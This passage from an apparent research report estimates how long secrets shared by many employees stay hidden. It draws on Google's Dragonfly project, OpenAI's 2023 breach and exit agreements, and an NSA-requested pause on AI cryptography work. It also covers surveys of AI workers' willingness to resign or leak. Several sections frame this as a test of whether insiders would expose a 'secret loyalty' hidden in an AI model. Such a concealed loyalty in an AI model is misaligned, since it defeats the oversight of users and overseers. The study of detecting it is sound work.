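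OpenAI confirmed the report the same day, according to Ray's *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (2026). Neither article indicates that an employee alerted the newspaper first, though that would explain why it had the story before any announcement. A company that wants credit for caution also has good reason to give an interview, so the case is poor evidence about how willing staff are to leak. But it does suggest that OpenAI's researchers had raised the concerns internally and that managers had listened.

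The source of another important story is unknown. In early December The New York Times, citing people familiar with the matter, reported that the National Security Agency (NSA) had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research. The NSA, the American agency that intercepts communications and breaks codes, feared that AI was getting close to breaking the encryption that protects the internet. The request had stayed secret for months, according to *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026).

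Reuters then reported, citing two people familiar with the matter, that Google had also paused similar work and that Anthropic had done so in October (Faisal (2026), in *NSA Weighs Security Clearances for AI Code-Breaking*). The NSA was also considering rules that would give it a first look at important findings and require security clearances for the AI researchers doing the most sensitive work, and had already shared these proposals with the companies.

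Researchers had a motive to talk. According to DoNews, a Chinese technology site that summarised the Reuters report, Reuters' sources said that AI researchers and cryptographers were frustrated by the pause, and one worried that foreign researchers might be barred from seeing their own results once the government classified them. But at least three companies and several parts of the government shared the secret. Company leaders may have wanted public support for resisting the rules, and officials may have wanted to prepare people for a change in encryption. The sources are all unnamed, and the published descriptions of them don't separate staff from officials.

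The sources revealed the pause and the reason for it, but did not disclose a usable method for breaking encryption. Two people told the Financial Times that the findings had not compromised RSA-2048, a widely used encryption standard. On 5 December OpenAI and Anthropic confirmed that their researchers had found mathematical weaknesses in some encryption, but did not explain them. If the government does require clearances, an employee who discloses such work could face prosecution as well as dismissal.

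### Why technical secrets seldom reach the press

Four of AIWI's 16 cases concern large business projects or dealings with government, and another four concern what Meta or xAI let their chatbots do. The rest are about safety staffing and testing, disputes among leaders, research and benchmarks, and the treatment of critics and leakers. None of the published material included a model's weights, its full training code or a way past a company's security. The older leaks were much the same. The Maven emails revealed Google's commercial plans and OpenAI's exit papers showed how it treated departing staff, but neither would have helped a competitor build a better model.

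Training methods do sometimes leak in part. In 2025 reporters obtained a document with instructions for xAI's tutors on spotting political bias in Grok's answers and a warning against "activism". Four workers told Business Insider (*Inside Grok's war on woke*) that the training seemed to prioritize right-wing beliefs, and one described the goal as "the MAGA version of ChatGPT". The document covered how people should grade answers, which is a small but important part of making a model. Many junior workers had a copy, and its contents were politically interesting and easy to understand.

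Access therefore explains some of the pattern. A company can't easily keep a secret that it must send to hundreds of people. When xAI dismissed at least 500 annotators in September 2025, it told them by email, and reporters quickly saw several messages about it (New India Abroad's *Musk's xAI lays off hundreds of data annotators, Business Insider reports*). Companies have good reason to let far fewer people copy a finished model. But limited access doesn't explain everything. Ding, an ordinary software engineer, copied detailed plans for Google's computing systems for about a year. Many researchers also know how their company trains its models because they do the work, and they could describe it to a reporter without copying any files.

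Reporters' interests also affect what gets published. Most readers can understand why a chatbot shouldn't flirt with a child, but few could follow a description of a better training algorithm. A responsible newspaper also wouldn't print a model's weights or instructions for breaking encryption, even if it had them. Specialist readers are an exception, though Willison wanted more documents like Meta's because they describe how a model should behave, not so that he could copy the model.

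Many staff know technical secrets, and their own views on which leaks are justified are probably the main protection for those secrets. Publishing a training method would help rivals and seldom expose wrongdoing. The signatories of the Right to Warn letter asked for freedom to criticise their employers but accepted that trade secrets needed protection. Even Leopold Aschenbrenner, whom OpenAI dismissed for allegedly leaking, said he had checked his document for sensitive material before sharing it.

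OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies have lobbied against whistleblower laws because they worry about trade secrets, according to The Information. Press leaks so far give those worries little support, since they have rarely included technical secrets. But such secrets may reach competitors more often than they reach the press. An employee who takes a training method to a competitor has no reason to tell a journalist, and neither does the competitor. Ding's thefts became public because prosecutors charged him, and other people may have taken secrets without being caught.

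A secret loyalty in a model would be both a technical secret and a serious abuse. Employees who found one could describe it without handing over the model, but they would have difficulty getting anyone to confirm it. Reuters was able to question Meta about a rulebook that Meta could not realistically disown, and Business Insider was able to compare the accounts of a dozen workers. If only a few people knew about a loyalty and the company denied it, a reporter might have one frightened source, some code that few outsiders could interpret, and not enough proof to publish.

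## How long have secrets shared by many employees lasted?

Four secrets shared by many employees at Google or OpenAI lasted from about six months to about five years before the press reported them. The best documented is Project Dragonfly, Google's plan for a censored search engine in China. It stayed hidden for about 18 months, although as many as 300 people were working on it.

### How Google kept Dragonfly quiet

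Google ran a censored search engine in China from 2006 until 2010, when it withdrew over government censorship and hacking. In 2016 Sundar Pichai and a few other executives began planning a return, and engineers started building a prototype in early 2017. The prototype was a phone app that would block results on subjects such as human rights and peaceful protest, and link each person's searches to their phone number.

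The fullest account of the secrecy is The Intercept's *Google Shut Out Privacy and Security Teams From Secret China Project* (2018), which drew on four people who had worked on Dragonfly. Executives often discussed the project only in conversation and took no notes at high-level meetings. Managers told some staff they could lose their jobs if they mentioned it to colleagues outside the project. Scott Beaumont, who ran Google's business in China, kept the project's teams apart from one another. Staff were also told not to raise it directly with Pichai or Sergey Brin, the co-founder who had argued for the 2010 withdrawal. Brin later said he had known nothing about Dragonfly until the press exposed it.

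Beaumont also resisted internal review. Google's privacy, security and legal staff normally review every new product. In January 2017 Google gave the privacy review of Dragonfly to Yonatan Zunger, an engineer who had worked there for 14 years. The privacy and security teams, six to eight people in total, concluded that the Chinese authorities would expect Google to work as part of their system of policing and surveillance. Zunger planned to present this to Pichai, but the meeting went ahead in June 2017 without anyone telling him. Google's director of security and privacy later disputed such accounts and said she had seen no sidelining, according to AIWI's *Jack Poulson*.

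Zunger left Google for a start-up in 2017 and said he would probably have resigned in protest without that job offer. He had strong objections to Dragonfly and had written them down, but he did not speak about it on the record until November 2018, more than a year after he left and months after the secret was out.

### The August 2018 report and Jack Poulson's resignation

The Intercept revealed Google's Dragonfly project on 1 August 2018, using an anonymous source and documents marked confidential. The source opposed companies helping governments oppress people, and feared that other countries would copy whatever Google agreed to in China. The source said that only a few hundred of Google's 88,000 staff had known about the project.

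Managers quickly cut off access to documents about Dragonfly. On an internal forum, one employee wrote that the company had asked them and two teammates to work on the project, that it was "just as bad as the leak mentions", and that they had asked to come off it (The Intercept (2018)). The employee had raised objections with their manager, but told other colleagues only after someone else had gone to the press.

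More than 1,400 employees then signed a letter demanding more openness and an ombudsman to assess the ethical issues. Jack Poulson, a senior research scientist, resigned. Like most of his colleagues, he had learned of Dragonfly from the news. He worked on search in many languages, so Google could have used his work in the project without telling him. He raised his concerns with managers in early August, decided to resign in the middle of the month, and left on August 31. He told The Intercept (2018) that he believed about five people had resigned over Dragonfly and was surprised there weren't more. He recalled being told at his exit interview that Google could forgive his politics if he did nothing unforgivable, "like speaking to the press".

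Poulson's resignation was open dissent, since he left over a project that the press had already exposed. He made disclosures afterwards, in a letter to senators before a hearing on 26 September. He told them that a prototype would let a Chinese partner company look up someone's searches by phone number. It also contained code to ensure people in China saw only air-quality data their government had approved. Privacy reviewers had approved parts of the system after being told it involved no user data, and felt their colleagues had deliberately misled them, according to The Intercept's *Former Google Scientist Tells Senate to Act* (2018).

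Other staff had been investigating too. On 5 September an engineer whom Google had asked to work on Dragonfly posted a memo about it to an internal mailing list. The memo identified at least 215 people who seemed to work on the project full time. Human resources emailed staff who had opened or saved the memo, ordering them to delete it, and secretly tracked when they read the emails (The Intercept (2018)).

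Poulson told the senators that it had taken internal investigations to expose Dragonfly. The first source may therefore have been an employee who found out about the project, rather than someone Google had briefed. If so, the people Google briefed kept the secret even better than the dates suggest.

### How the project ended

The leak gave Google's privacy team information that Beaumont's side had withheld from it. Dragonfly's engineers had been collecting search queries from 265.com, a Chinese web directory that Google owned. They ran sample queries through Google, checked which of the resulting websites China's censorship system blocked, and compiled a blacklist of thousands. Privacy staff should have reviewed any such use of people's searches, but they learned of it from press reports in August. They confronted the executives in charge, and the engineers lost access to the data. The Intercept's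 *Google’s Secret China Project “Effectively Ended” After Internal Confrontation* (2018) quotes a source who said losing the data had stopped progress. Google moved several groups of engineers to other work.

On 11 December 2018 Pichai told a committee of the House of Representatives that Google had no plans to launch a search service in China, but would not rule one out. He said that "over 100 people" had worked on Dragonfly at one point. People who had worked on it told The Intercept (2018) that the number was closer to 300.

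Some employees who distrusted Pichai's answer began monitoring the project's code. They counted about 500 changes in December and more than 400 in January and February, and found that Google's budget still assigned about 100 people to Dragonfly. Sources told The Intercept (2019) that these people might only have been finishing old tasks. On 16 July 2019, Karan Bhatia, a Google vice-president, told a Senate hearing that the company had "terminated" the project, according to a transcript published by Senator Josh Hawley's office in *Senator Hawley Grills Google Exec During Judiciary Committee Hearing* (2019). Google did not promise to stay out of censored search permanently.

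The leak was probably the main cause of Dragonfly's end, but managers had also told staff that the biggest obstacle to a launch was America's trade war with China, which had slowed talks with officials in Beijing. Even without the leak, Google could have kept the project secret for only a few more months, because it planned to launch the app between January and April 2019. According to one source, Beaumont ideally wanted most people to first hear of Dragonfly on the day it launched. That required his staff to stay quiet for about two years, and they did so for about three-quarters of that time.

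### OpenAI's security breach

In early 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging systems and stole details of its technology from a forum where employees discussed their work. The hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and stores its models. Executives told staff about the breach at a company-wide meeting in April 2023 but did not tell the public or the FBI. They reasoned that the hacker had taken nothing about customers or partners, and they thought the hacker was a private person rather than a foreign government. This account comes from a New York Times report that The Star republished as *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024).

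After a breach at OpenAI, some employees worried that China could steal the company's technology in the same way, and questioned how seriously OpenAI took security. The breach prompted Leopold Aschenbrenner to send the board the security memo that he later linked to his dismissal. He alluded to the incident on a podcast in June 2024. The New York Times published the story on 4 July, citing two unnamed people. Fortune (2024) noted that OpenAI had not previously disclosed the breach.

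The secret had lasted about 15 months. Everyone at the meeting knew the same thing, so a leaker would have been hard to trace. At least some of those people were also unhappy. But OpenAI was the victim of the hack, and its staff could reasonably think publicity would help other hackers more than it would help the public. Employees may need a strong reason to leak as well as a safe way to do it.

### The numbers and delays

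The table adds Project Maven and OpenAI's exit agreements. The last column shows one leak divided by the number of people who knew and by the number of years the secret lasted.

| Secret | Hidden from | Published | Time hidden | People who knew | Leaks per person per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google's work on Maven | September 2017 | March 2018 | 6 months | Unknown, but on at least a dozen teams by January 2018 | Unknown |
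| Project Dragonfly | Early 2017 | August 2018 | 18 months | About 300 | 0.22% |
| OpenAI's security breach | April 2023 | July 2024 | 15 months | Probably fewer than 770 | Above 0.10% |
| OpenAI's exit agreements | 2019 | May 2024 | About 5 years | Over 500 leavers by the end | About 0.04% |

Some of the headcounts are weak. Nobody has published how many people OpenAI told about the breach, so the table uses the company's total headcount seven months later as an upper limit. The figure for the exit agreements is the estimate AIWI cites, which leaves out the lawyers and managers who wrote the terms.

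The table also counts everyone as having known from the first day. In fact, Google added people to Dragonfly over time, and OpenAI's departing employees signed one by one. If the number of people who knew rose steadily from zero, the average group would be half the final size, and the leak rates for those two secrets would double, to 0.44% and 0.08%.

### Grimes's model of how secrets fail

Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, built a simple model of how long a group can keep a secret. He wanted to show that a faked moon landing, or a hidden cure for cancer, would have involved too many people to stay secret for long.

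The model starts with *p*, the chance that one person who knows the secret exposes it in a given year, either on purpose or by accident. If *N* people know, the chance that all of them keep quiet for the year is (1 − *p*)^*N*. The chance that at least one does not is therefore:

hazard = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*

Grimes uses this as the hazard, the average number of exposing leaks per year. He treats leaks as random events that can happen at any moment, so the chance that the secret has come out after *t* years is:

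chance of exposure = 1 − exp(−*t* × hazard)

To estimate *p*, he used three secrets that insiders had exposed and assumed that, by the time each came out, its chance of exposure had reached at least one half.

- The US National Security Agency collected internet users' data under a programme called PRISM, which the contractor Edward Snowden revealed after about six years. Grimes used the agency's total staff of 30,000, which gives 4.09 leaks per million people per year.
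- In the Tuskegee study, US government doctors left black men with syphilis untreated for 25 years after penicillin had become a known cure. Grimes used 6,700 people, the modern officer corps of the entire Public Health Service, and got 4.20 per million.
- At the FBI's forensic laboratory, Frederic Whitehurst wrote hundreds of letters to his superiors about unsound tests before he exposed them. With 500 staff and six years, the rate is 245 per million.

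Grimes used the lowest of the three, about 4 in a million, for his main results. He counted all of the NSA's staff, though he knew most had probably never heard of PRISM, because a larger headcount makes people look better at keeping secrets. He wanted to show that the moon hoax would fail even on assumptions that favoured the hoaxers, so his figure is a deliberate lower limit rather than a best guess.

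The model also has a mathematical flaw: it uses a probability as its hazard, so the hazard can never exceed one per year, however many people know. A secret known to a billion people would still have a 37% chance of surviving the first year and would take three years to reach a 95% chance of exposure. Grimes calculated that a moon hoax involving 411,000 people would take 3.68 years to reach 95%. Using *N* times *p* as the hazard removes this limit and cuts the time to about 1.8 years.

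Because of this ceiling, the answer also depends on whether one counts in years or weeks, and it should not. Grimes (2021), in *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories*, switched to weeks, so the hazard could reach one per week. He found that about 887,000 drug company employees would reach a 95% chance of exposure in 45 weeks, whereas a group of 714,000 in the 2016 paper needed more than three years. The later group was somewhat larger, but most of the difference comes from the change of unit. The calculations below use *N* × *p*.

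### A leak rate from Dragonfly

If 300 people kept Dragonfly secret for a year and a half, they kept it for 450 person-years. One leak in 450 person-years is a rate of 0.22% per person per year, about 540 times Grimes's figure. At his rate, Dragonfly would have had less than a 1 in 500 chance of leaking within 18 months.

Other reasonable inputs give higher rates. The rate is about 0.8% if we use Pichai's figure of just over 100 people and count only the 15 months since May 2017, the date of the earliest project code that the memo's author found. Many of the 300 may have understood only their own part of the work, because Beaumont kept the teams apart. Leaving them out would also raise the rate.

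Much of the gap between Dragonfly and Grimes's figure comes from his inflated headcounts. His estimate for the FBI laboratory, the only one of his three based on a fairly small group, is 0.0245%, and Dragonfly's rate is only nine times that. The rates for the OpenAI secrets fall between those two. Together, the three secrets with headcounts produced three leaks in roughly 3,900 person-years, or about 0.08% per person per year.

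This estimate still rests on very few leaks, so it shows only the rough scale of the risk. If the true rate was constant, any rate from about 0.006% to 0.8% could easily have produced Dragonfly's delay by chance.

### Secrets that nobody exposed

The larger problem is that every secret in the calculation came out. Grimes acknowledges that using only exposed conspiracies might make his leak rate too high, but thinks his other choices more than make up for it. That is plausible for the NSA, where he counted thousands of people who didn't know the secret. The same argument doesn't apply to Dragonfly, for which 300 is a realistic headcount.

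A fair estimate would also count the people who kept similar secrets. If Google had one other secret like Dragonfly, known to as many people for as long, and nobody exposed it, there would be one leak in 900 person-years and the rate would halve to 0.11%. With nine other such secrets, the rate would be 0.022%. Google would have needed about 540 to bring the rate down to Grimes's figure, which is hard to believe of projects that troubled so many of the people working on them.

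Any estimate of how long shared secrets last depends on which secrets are treated as comparable. Large technology companies routinely hide new products until launch, and counting all of those would make their staff look extremely discreet, but few employees feel any moral pressure to reveal the design of a new phone. Secrets that staff think are wrong must be much rarer.

The next table gives the chance that a secret comes out within three years at Dragonfly's rate, at a tenth of that rate (as if nine similar secrets had stayed hidden), and at Grimes's rate.

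| People who know | Dragonfly's rate (0.22%) | A tenth of it (0.022%) | Grimes's rate (0.0004%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3% | 0.3% | 0.006% |
| 20 | 12% | 1.3% | 0.02% |
| 100 | 49% | 6% | 0.1% |
| 300 | 86% | 18% | 0.4% |

The number of people matters as much as the rate. Grimes thought that conspirators who succeed probably do so more by keeping their group small than by being unusually discreet. By his estimate, about 2,500 people could share a secret for five years with a 5% chance of exposure. At Dragonfly's rate, the limit would be four people. Even at that rate, a secret loyalty known to only five people would very probably stay secret for three years if it could be exposed only by one of them.

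### Why one person's silence depends on another's

Grimes assumes that each person decides independently and that the chance of a leak stays the same however long the secret has lasted. Neither assumption was true of Dragonfly. *Google China Censored Search Coverage* (Gallagher, 2018), a dated list of articles by the reporter who broke the story, shows how quickly more material followed, including the memo in September and the transcript of a private meeting in October. After leaking nothing to the press for 18 months, staff leaked repeatedly within three months. Once the project was public, a new source was confirming a known story instead of starting one, and had colleagues who were also angry.

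Something similar happened at OpenAI in 2024, when the exit agreements became public in May, the Right to Warn letter and Aschenbrenner's podcast interview followed in June, and news of the breach came out in July. People who see others speak out without suffering much may decide to do the same, though the timing could be a coincidence.

Employees can also share a reason to stay silent. Google's threats of dismissal applied to many of the people on Dragonfly, and OpenAI's exit terms put every departing employee's shares at risk. Dentith (2022), in *Suspicious conspiracy theories*, discusses the philosopher Charles Pigden's idea that a conspiracy is "defectible" when betraying it brings small penalties and large rewards. Dentith adds that these penalties and rewards change over time, for example when a new government would welcome a confession that the old one would have punished. The exit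 agreements fit Pigden's idea, since their signatories had the most to lose and the lowest leak rate in the first table.

When leak rates differ between secrets, large groups can be less likely to expose a secret than the model implies. Suppose 300 people share each of a company's secrets for five years, and the average leak rate is Dragonfly's 0.22%. If every secret leaks at that rate, only about 4% of them survive. If instead half the secrets are protected by threats so effective that nobody ever talks, and the other half leak at twice the average rate, the average is still 0.22% but about 50% survive. Telling another thousand employees would not expose any of the protected ones.

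## What do AI workers say they would do?

Many AI workers say they would refuse military or surveillance work they dislike, and some say they would resign over it, but far fewer have done so. In a 2019 survey, 31% of machine-learning researchers said they would quit, or threaten to, if their organisation began developing weapons that could pick targets and fire without a person involved. As a rough comparison, only about one Google employee in 6,700 resigned over Project Maven in 2018. Nearly all the surveys are about open dissent, and none of those described here covers whether people would reveal a secret their leaders were hiding.

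### Two early surveys on military work

*Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues, 2021) reports a survey of researchers with papers accepted at NeurIPS or ICML, the field's two leading conferences. Of the 3,030 researchers emailed in September and October 2019, 524 (17%) answered at least part of the survey. Each respondent saw questions about two of three uses of AI: lethal autonomous weapons, surveillance tools for intelligence agencies, and software for military logistics.

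Respondents first said whether they supported or opposed other researchers in their country doing such work. Those who opposed it then imagined that their own organisation had decided to do it, and answered "which, if any, of the following actions would you take?" The options ranged from doing nothing to resigning, and included speaking to the media anonymously or openly.

Respondents most opposed work on autonomous weapons, with 58% strongly against it, compared with 20% strongly against work on surveillance and 6% strongly against work on logistics. Among those who opposed work on the weapons, 75% said they would avoid it themselves and 42% said they would resign or threaten to. Most also said they would complain to a superior and sign a petition, and fewer than 1% said they would do nothing. Of everyone who answered about the weapons, 31% said they would resign or threaten to, and 25%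 said they would speak out publicly.

The respondents risked little by giving these answers. About 80% worked in universities, and a third were still doctoral students, so few can have expected an order to build a weapon. The option "resign or threaten to resign" also combines people who would leave with people who would only threaten to. The respondents answered a year after Google dropped Maven, a decision that 59% of them supported and 9% opposed, so they had a recent example of a protest that worked.

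*“Cool Projects” or “Expanding the Efficiency of the Murderous American War Machine?”* (Aiken, Kagan and Page, 2020), a survey for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University, found people in industry much less hostile to military work. Between March and May 2020, the researchers emailed about 4,000 people with AI skills at American companies, and 160 replied. Of those who gave a general view, 38% felt positive about working on AI projects funded by the Defense Department, nearly 40% were neutral, and less than a quarter felt negative.

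In an experiment within the survey, each person read about one of five contracts that their employer was supposedly thinking of bidding for, then said whether they would work on it and what else they would do. Of those who read about a contract to predict extreme weather for American disaster relief, 86% were willing to work on it, compared with 42% for a contract to give American soldiers augmented-reality headsets in battle. Across all five contracts, 36% said they would ask to join the project, 24% would do nothing and 20% would avoid working on it. Public protest, resignation and speaking out publicly were the least popular choices.

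Only 19 to 27 people read each version, so the percentages for single contracts could easily be wrong by 20 points. The 4% response rate is a bigger problem, because the people who ignored the email may have had different views. Even so, CSET later compared these results with another survey's and found that most tech workers in both were willing to do defence work.

The two surveys are largely compatible. A headset that helps a soldier is very different from a weapon that fires on its own, and a company engineer has more reason than a professor to imagine losing a job. Together, the surveys suggest that AI workers object to particular uses of their work more than to the military itself. This fits the views of protesters at Google and OpenAI who would have accepted a Pentagon contract with firm limits.

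Aiken and colleagues also found that only 17% of respondents always knew who was funding the projects they worked on. Workers who say they would refuse a military project may not get the chance to if nobody tells them the project is military.

### What engineers did about their concerns

In *It's about power* (2023), Widder, Zhen and colleagues asked software engineers whether they had "ever had ethical concerns" about a system they had to work on and what they did about it, rather than what they would do in a hypothetical case. They received 115 responses between May and August 2022 and interviewed 21 of the respondents. They recruited through social media, programming sites and ethics discussion groups, so the results can't show how common any reaction is, but they do show what obstacles people face when they try to act.

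Military uses were the most common concern, raised by 17 people, followed by privacy, advertising and surveillance. Small problems were the easiest to fix. When an engineer found a possible fault in simulations of construction cranes, the company investigated eagerly because nobody there wanted an accident. An engineer at a payday lender thought the whole business was wrong but saw no point in saying so, because that would mean asking the founders to close the company.

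Some engineers refused openly. One told a manager to discipline or fire him rather than make him rush out a hospital software update that he thought would endanger patients, and management reconsidered. Others resisted without telling anyone. One engineer who was told to build a system to get around spam filters deliberately built a bad one, and another only pretended to do the work. Quiet sabotage can delay a project, but colleagues and the public don't learn of the engineer's objection.

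Resignation had mixed results. One contractor heard that the client had cancelled his project after he left. Another engineer, the only capable developer on a project, guessed that it was never used without him. In a third case the company hired a replacement, and the engineer later wondered whether it would have been better to take the contract and do it badly.

One interviewee suspected that a client would start breaking rules, so he asked for every document he could get and planned "just to walk into the FBI". He didn't report, even though he had a plan and a way of getting evidence, which is more than a survey respondent has when ticking a box.

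Money and families to support were common obstacles. Engineers on American work visas might have to leave the country if they didn't find another job quickly. One man said an inheritance had made it easier for him to quit. Another thought software engineers had a special duty to be difficult about ethics because they could always find work, even in the 2008 financial crisis. He said this in 2022, and recent layoffs have weakened that argument.

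### Newer surveys of coders and product managers

*A New Digital Divide?* (Miklian and Hoelscher, 2025) reports a mid-2024 smartphone survey of 421 software developers in and around Silicon Valley. Respondents were asked what they would do if they felt pressure to restrict people's freedoms in their work, such as by building a security feature that could be used to watch citizens. About 74% said they would still build it, and 26% said they would refuse or escalate the issue.

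The 26% figure is low for a question that carried no risk to answer, especially as people tend to give surveys the respectable answer. Over half the developers regretted the social impact of a project at their current company, so the figure isn't low because they thought their work harmless. But the example was mild, as many ordinary security features could be used for surveillance. Miklian and Hoelscher also counted refusing and telling a manager as one answer, so fewer than 26% would refuse, unless everyone who gave that answer meant they would refuse.

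The survey's sample wasn't random, and it covered coders in general rather than people who train AI models. Among developers at small start-ups, 38% thought their product was doing more harm than good, compared with 11% at large firms. The researchers suggest that staff at big companies may be more cautious about admitting harm. If so, surveys could understate how worried they are.

In *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers*, Smith, Luka and colleagues (2026) interviewed 25 product managers and surveyed 303 who used generative AI in their jobs or products. Product managers decide much of what a software team works on. They mostly saw themselves as applying standards set higher up, although engineers often assume they can stop an unethical product. They could review their own team's work or protect private data on their own initiative, but they needed the organisation's backing to delay a launch or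 run an audit. Commitment from leaders made some responsible practices up to 14 times more likely, so these practices may be less likely when the leaders are the problem.

### AIWI's surveys of frontier AI staff

AIWI has tried to survey staff at frontier AI companies. Its founder, Karl Koch, gave early results from one survey in a 2025 podcast interview, The Cognitive Revolution's *The AI Whistleblower Initiative*. He said 55% of respondents did not know about a whistleblowing policy that their company claimed to have. Most had received no training on it. More than 90% couldn't name an organisation that supports whistleblowers, and roughly half had little confidence that they could judge whether something was a serious risk.

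Koch gave these percentages without saying how many people had answered. While planning its work, and separately from the survey, AIWI had consulted about 170 AI governance researchers and some insiders. It recruited survey respondents partly through its own network, which probably favoured people already interested in whistleblowing. On one question, every respondent doubted that the government would understand or act on a report. This unanimity suggests a small or like-minded sample, so the 55% is best read as a sign that ignorance of these policies is common.

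Not knowing a company's procedures could make workers either more or less likely to leak. Koch said some respondents thought the only thing they could do about an important problem was go straight to a journalist. Others may do nothing because they don't want to ask. AIWI's *Call on AI Companies* quotes one insider who found it "uncomfortable to inquire" about the company's procedures.

AIWI developed another survey with Coventry University, whose ethics board approved it. Staff of Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta can take part. The core questions take five minutes and an optional extension takes ten. The questions cover which concerns staff know they can raise, how they judge those concerns, which channels they would use and what stops them from speaking up. Every question is optional, including the one about which company the person works for. AIWI plans to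 publish a report on the results.

An anonymous survey has an obvious weakness, which is that anyone could pretend to work at OpenAI. AIWI uses four checks:

- It recruits through routes that give some indication of where respondents work.
- It looks for odd patterns in how people move through the survey.
- It includes trivial questions that only someone inside these companies should be able to answer.
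- It removes sets of answers that contradict one another in ways that suggest bad faith.

The trivia questions should screen out most outsiders, though perhaps not a former employee or a well-informed friend. None of the checks can make the sample representative. AIWI also promises to collect no metadata, but says elsewhere on the same page that it monitors "metadata on survey completion". The promise may only mean that AIWI records nothing that identifies anyone, but the staff it most wants to hear from are the ones likely to notice the apparent contradiction.

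### How much to discount the answers

Gallup has asked ordinary employees whether they would report unethical behaviour and whether they have done so. In *Only 4 in 10 Employees Report Unethical Behavior*, Wetherell and Pendell write that nine in ten employees in a 2020 survey said they would report it if they saw it in future. Only 40% of employees who knew of such behaviour had reported it, seven points lower than before the pandemic.

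Dividing 40 by 90 suggests that a little under half of the people who say they would report actually do. If the same ratio held for AI researchers, about 11% would speak out publicly, compared with the 25% who told Zhang and colleagues that they would.

I would not put much weight on that 11%, but the report's earlier cases suggest it is too high.

The table compares what AI workers said they would do with the closest real events. The petition figure comes from Zhang and colleagues' results, which imply that about 74% of those asked opposed the weapons work and that more than half of those opponents would sign a petition.

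| Action | Said they would | Did it | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report unethical conduct | 90% of employees | 40% of those who knew of some | About 2 times |
| Sign a petition | At least 37% of machine-learning researchers | 6% of Google staff, over Maven | About 6 times or more |
| Resign, or threaten to | 31% of machine-learning researchers | 0.015% of Google staff resigned over Maven | About 2,000 times |

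The last two rows exaggerate the gap. Maven's software analysed footage and did not fire weapons, many Google employees were not AI researchers, and threatening to resign is much easier than resigning. DeepMind in April 2026 is a closer match, because its staff were AI specialists and experts thought Google's Pentagon contract did not firmly rule out autonomous weapons. Roughly 2% of DeepMind staff had signed the letter against classified work when it went to Pichai, though staff had little time to sign and some never heard about it. The gap probably does widen as the action demands more of workers, so no single discount to their stated intentions will fit every action from signing a petition to resigning.

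People can also do more than a survey would predict. In November 2023, 97% of OpenAI's staff signed a letter saying they might resign, about three times the share of Zhang and colleagues' respondents who said they would quit or threaten to. The OpenAI staff were acting together and had a promise of jobs at Microsoft, and in the end they didn't have to leave.

Even Gallup's gap is hard to interpret. The nine-in-ten figure covers employees in general, while the four-in-ten figure covers only those who had come across misconduct, who may more often have worked for bosses they didn't trust. Employees who strongly agreed that their employer would do the right thing were 24 percentage points more likely to report misconduct. Some of those who kept quiet may also have known that a colleague had already reported the problem.

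The larger difficulty in exposing a hidden fact is that employees may report it only inside the company. If five employees know a secret and each independently has a 40% chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is about 92%. Yet as many as 300 people worked on Google's Dragonfly project, and it stayed out of the press for 18 months. Several of them did object, but to their managers or in internal reviews. An engineer who found a secret loyalty in a model and reported it only to the executive who had ordered it would still count among Gallup's four in ten.

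## Do AI staff leak more than ordinary corporate staff?

AI staff criticise their employers in public much more often than ordinary corporate staff do, but it is unclear whether they disclose hidden facts more often. For every 1,000 people OpenAI employed in 2024, between three and nine departing or former staff criticised it publicly. At that rate, an ordinary company with 100,000 employees would have 300 to 900 public critics a year. Disclosure rates are harder to compare, because surveys count employees who say they reported misconduct to any outsider, while the AI record includes only disclosures that became public.

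### How often ordinary employees go outside

The Ethics Resource Center, an American non-profit, surveyed private-sector workers every few years about misconduct. Its *Inside the Mind of a Whistleblower* (2012) gives results from 2011, when 45% of employees said they had seen misconduct in the past year. Of those, 65% reported it to someone, usually a supervisor, and 18% of those who reported it went outside the company at some point.

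The 18% is a share of the employees who reported misconduct. Out of 1,000 employees, 450 saw misconduct, about 293 reported it and about 53, or one in 19 of all employees, took it outside. The law firm Davis Polk's *Survey Shows Employees Use Internal Channels for Reporting Misconduct* (2012) wrongly applies the 18% to all employees, stating that one in six had gone to regulators or other outsiders.

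Of those 53 people, 44 (about 84%) went outside only after telling someone at the company. About eight started outside, and half of those later told their employer as well. The Ethics Resource Center also writes that 2% of "employees" only ever went outside. This must mean 2% of those who reported, or about six people in 1,000, because 2% of all employees would be 20 people, more than the number who started outside.

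Later surveys allow a rough check. The Ethics Resource Center's *National Business Ethics Survey of the U.S. Workforce* (2014) covers 6,420 employees in 2013. The Ethics & Compliance Initiative's *The State of Ethics & Compliance in the Workplace* (2024) has the latest American results, from 2,845 employees in 2023, and its *The Global Business Ethics Survey* covers 42 countries. The Institute of Business Ethics' *Ethics at Work 2024* (2024) covers over 12,000 workers in 16 countries. For the last three, the table assumes that 18% to 20% of those who reported misconduct went outside their company, as in the two older American surveys.

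| Survey | Saw misconduct | Reported it, of those who saw it | Went outside, of those who reported | Went outside, per 1,000 employees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ethics Resource Center, US, 2011 | 45% | 65% | 18% | 53 |
| Ethics Resource Center, US, 2013 | 41% | 63% | 20% | 52 |
| Ethics & Compliance Initiative, US, 2023 | 46% | 64% | 18–20% (assumed) | 53–59 |
| Ethics & Compliance Initiative, 42 countries, 2022–23 | 65% | 72% | 18–20% (assumed) | 84–94 |
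| Institute of Business Ethics, 16 countries, 2024 | 25% | 64% | 18–20% (assumed) | 29–32 |

The range is wide partly because surveys ask the question differently. The global survey gave people a list of 26 specific offences, which probably reminded them of things they would not otherwise have called misconduct. In the 2011 American survey, the number of employees who had witnessed something on such a list was more than twice the number who said they had seen misconduct. *Trust @Work* (2026), a survey by Outten & Golden, a law firm that represents whistleblowers, found that only 22% of more than 1,000 Americans had witnessed unethical or illegal conduct at work. For American employees, 30 to 60 per 1,000 is a reasonable range.

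Few of these people can have gone to a newspaper. In 2013, 9% of those who reported (about 23 per 1,000 employees) went to a public authority, and 13% (about 34 per 1,000) told some other outsider. Some did both. The survey did not separate journalists from other outsiders, who could include lawyers, customers or friends.

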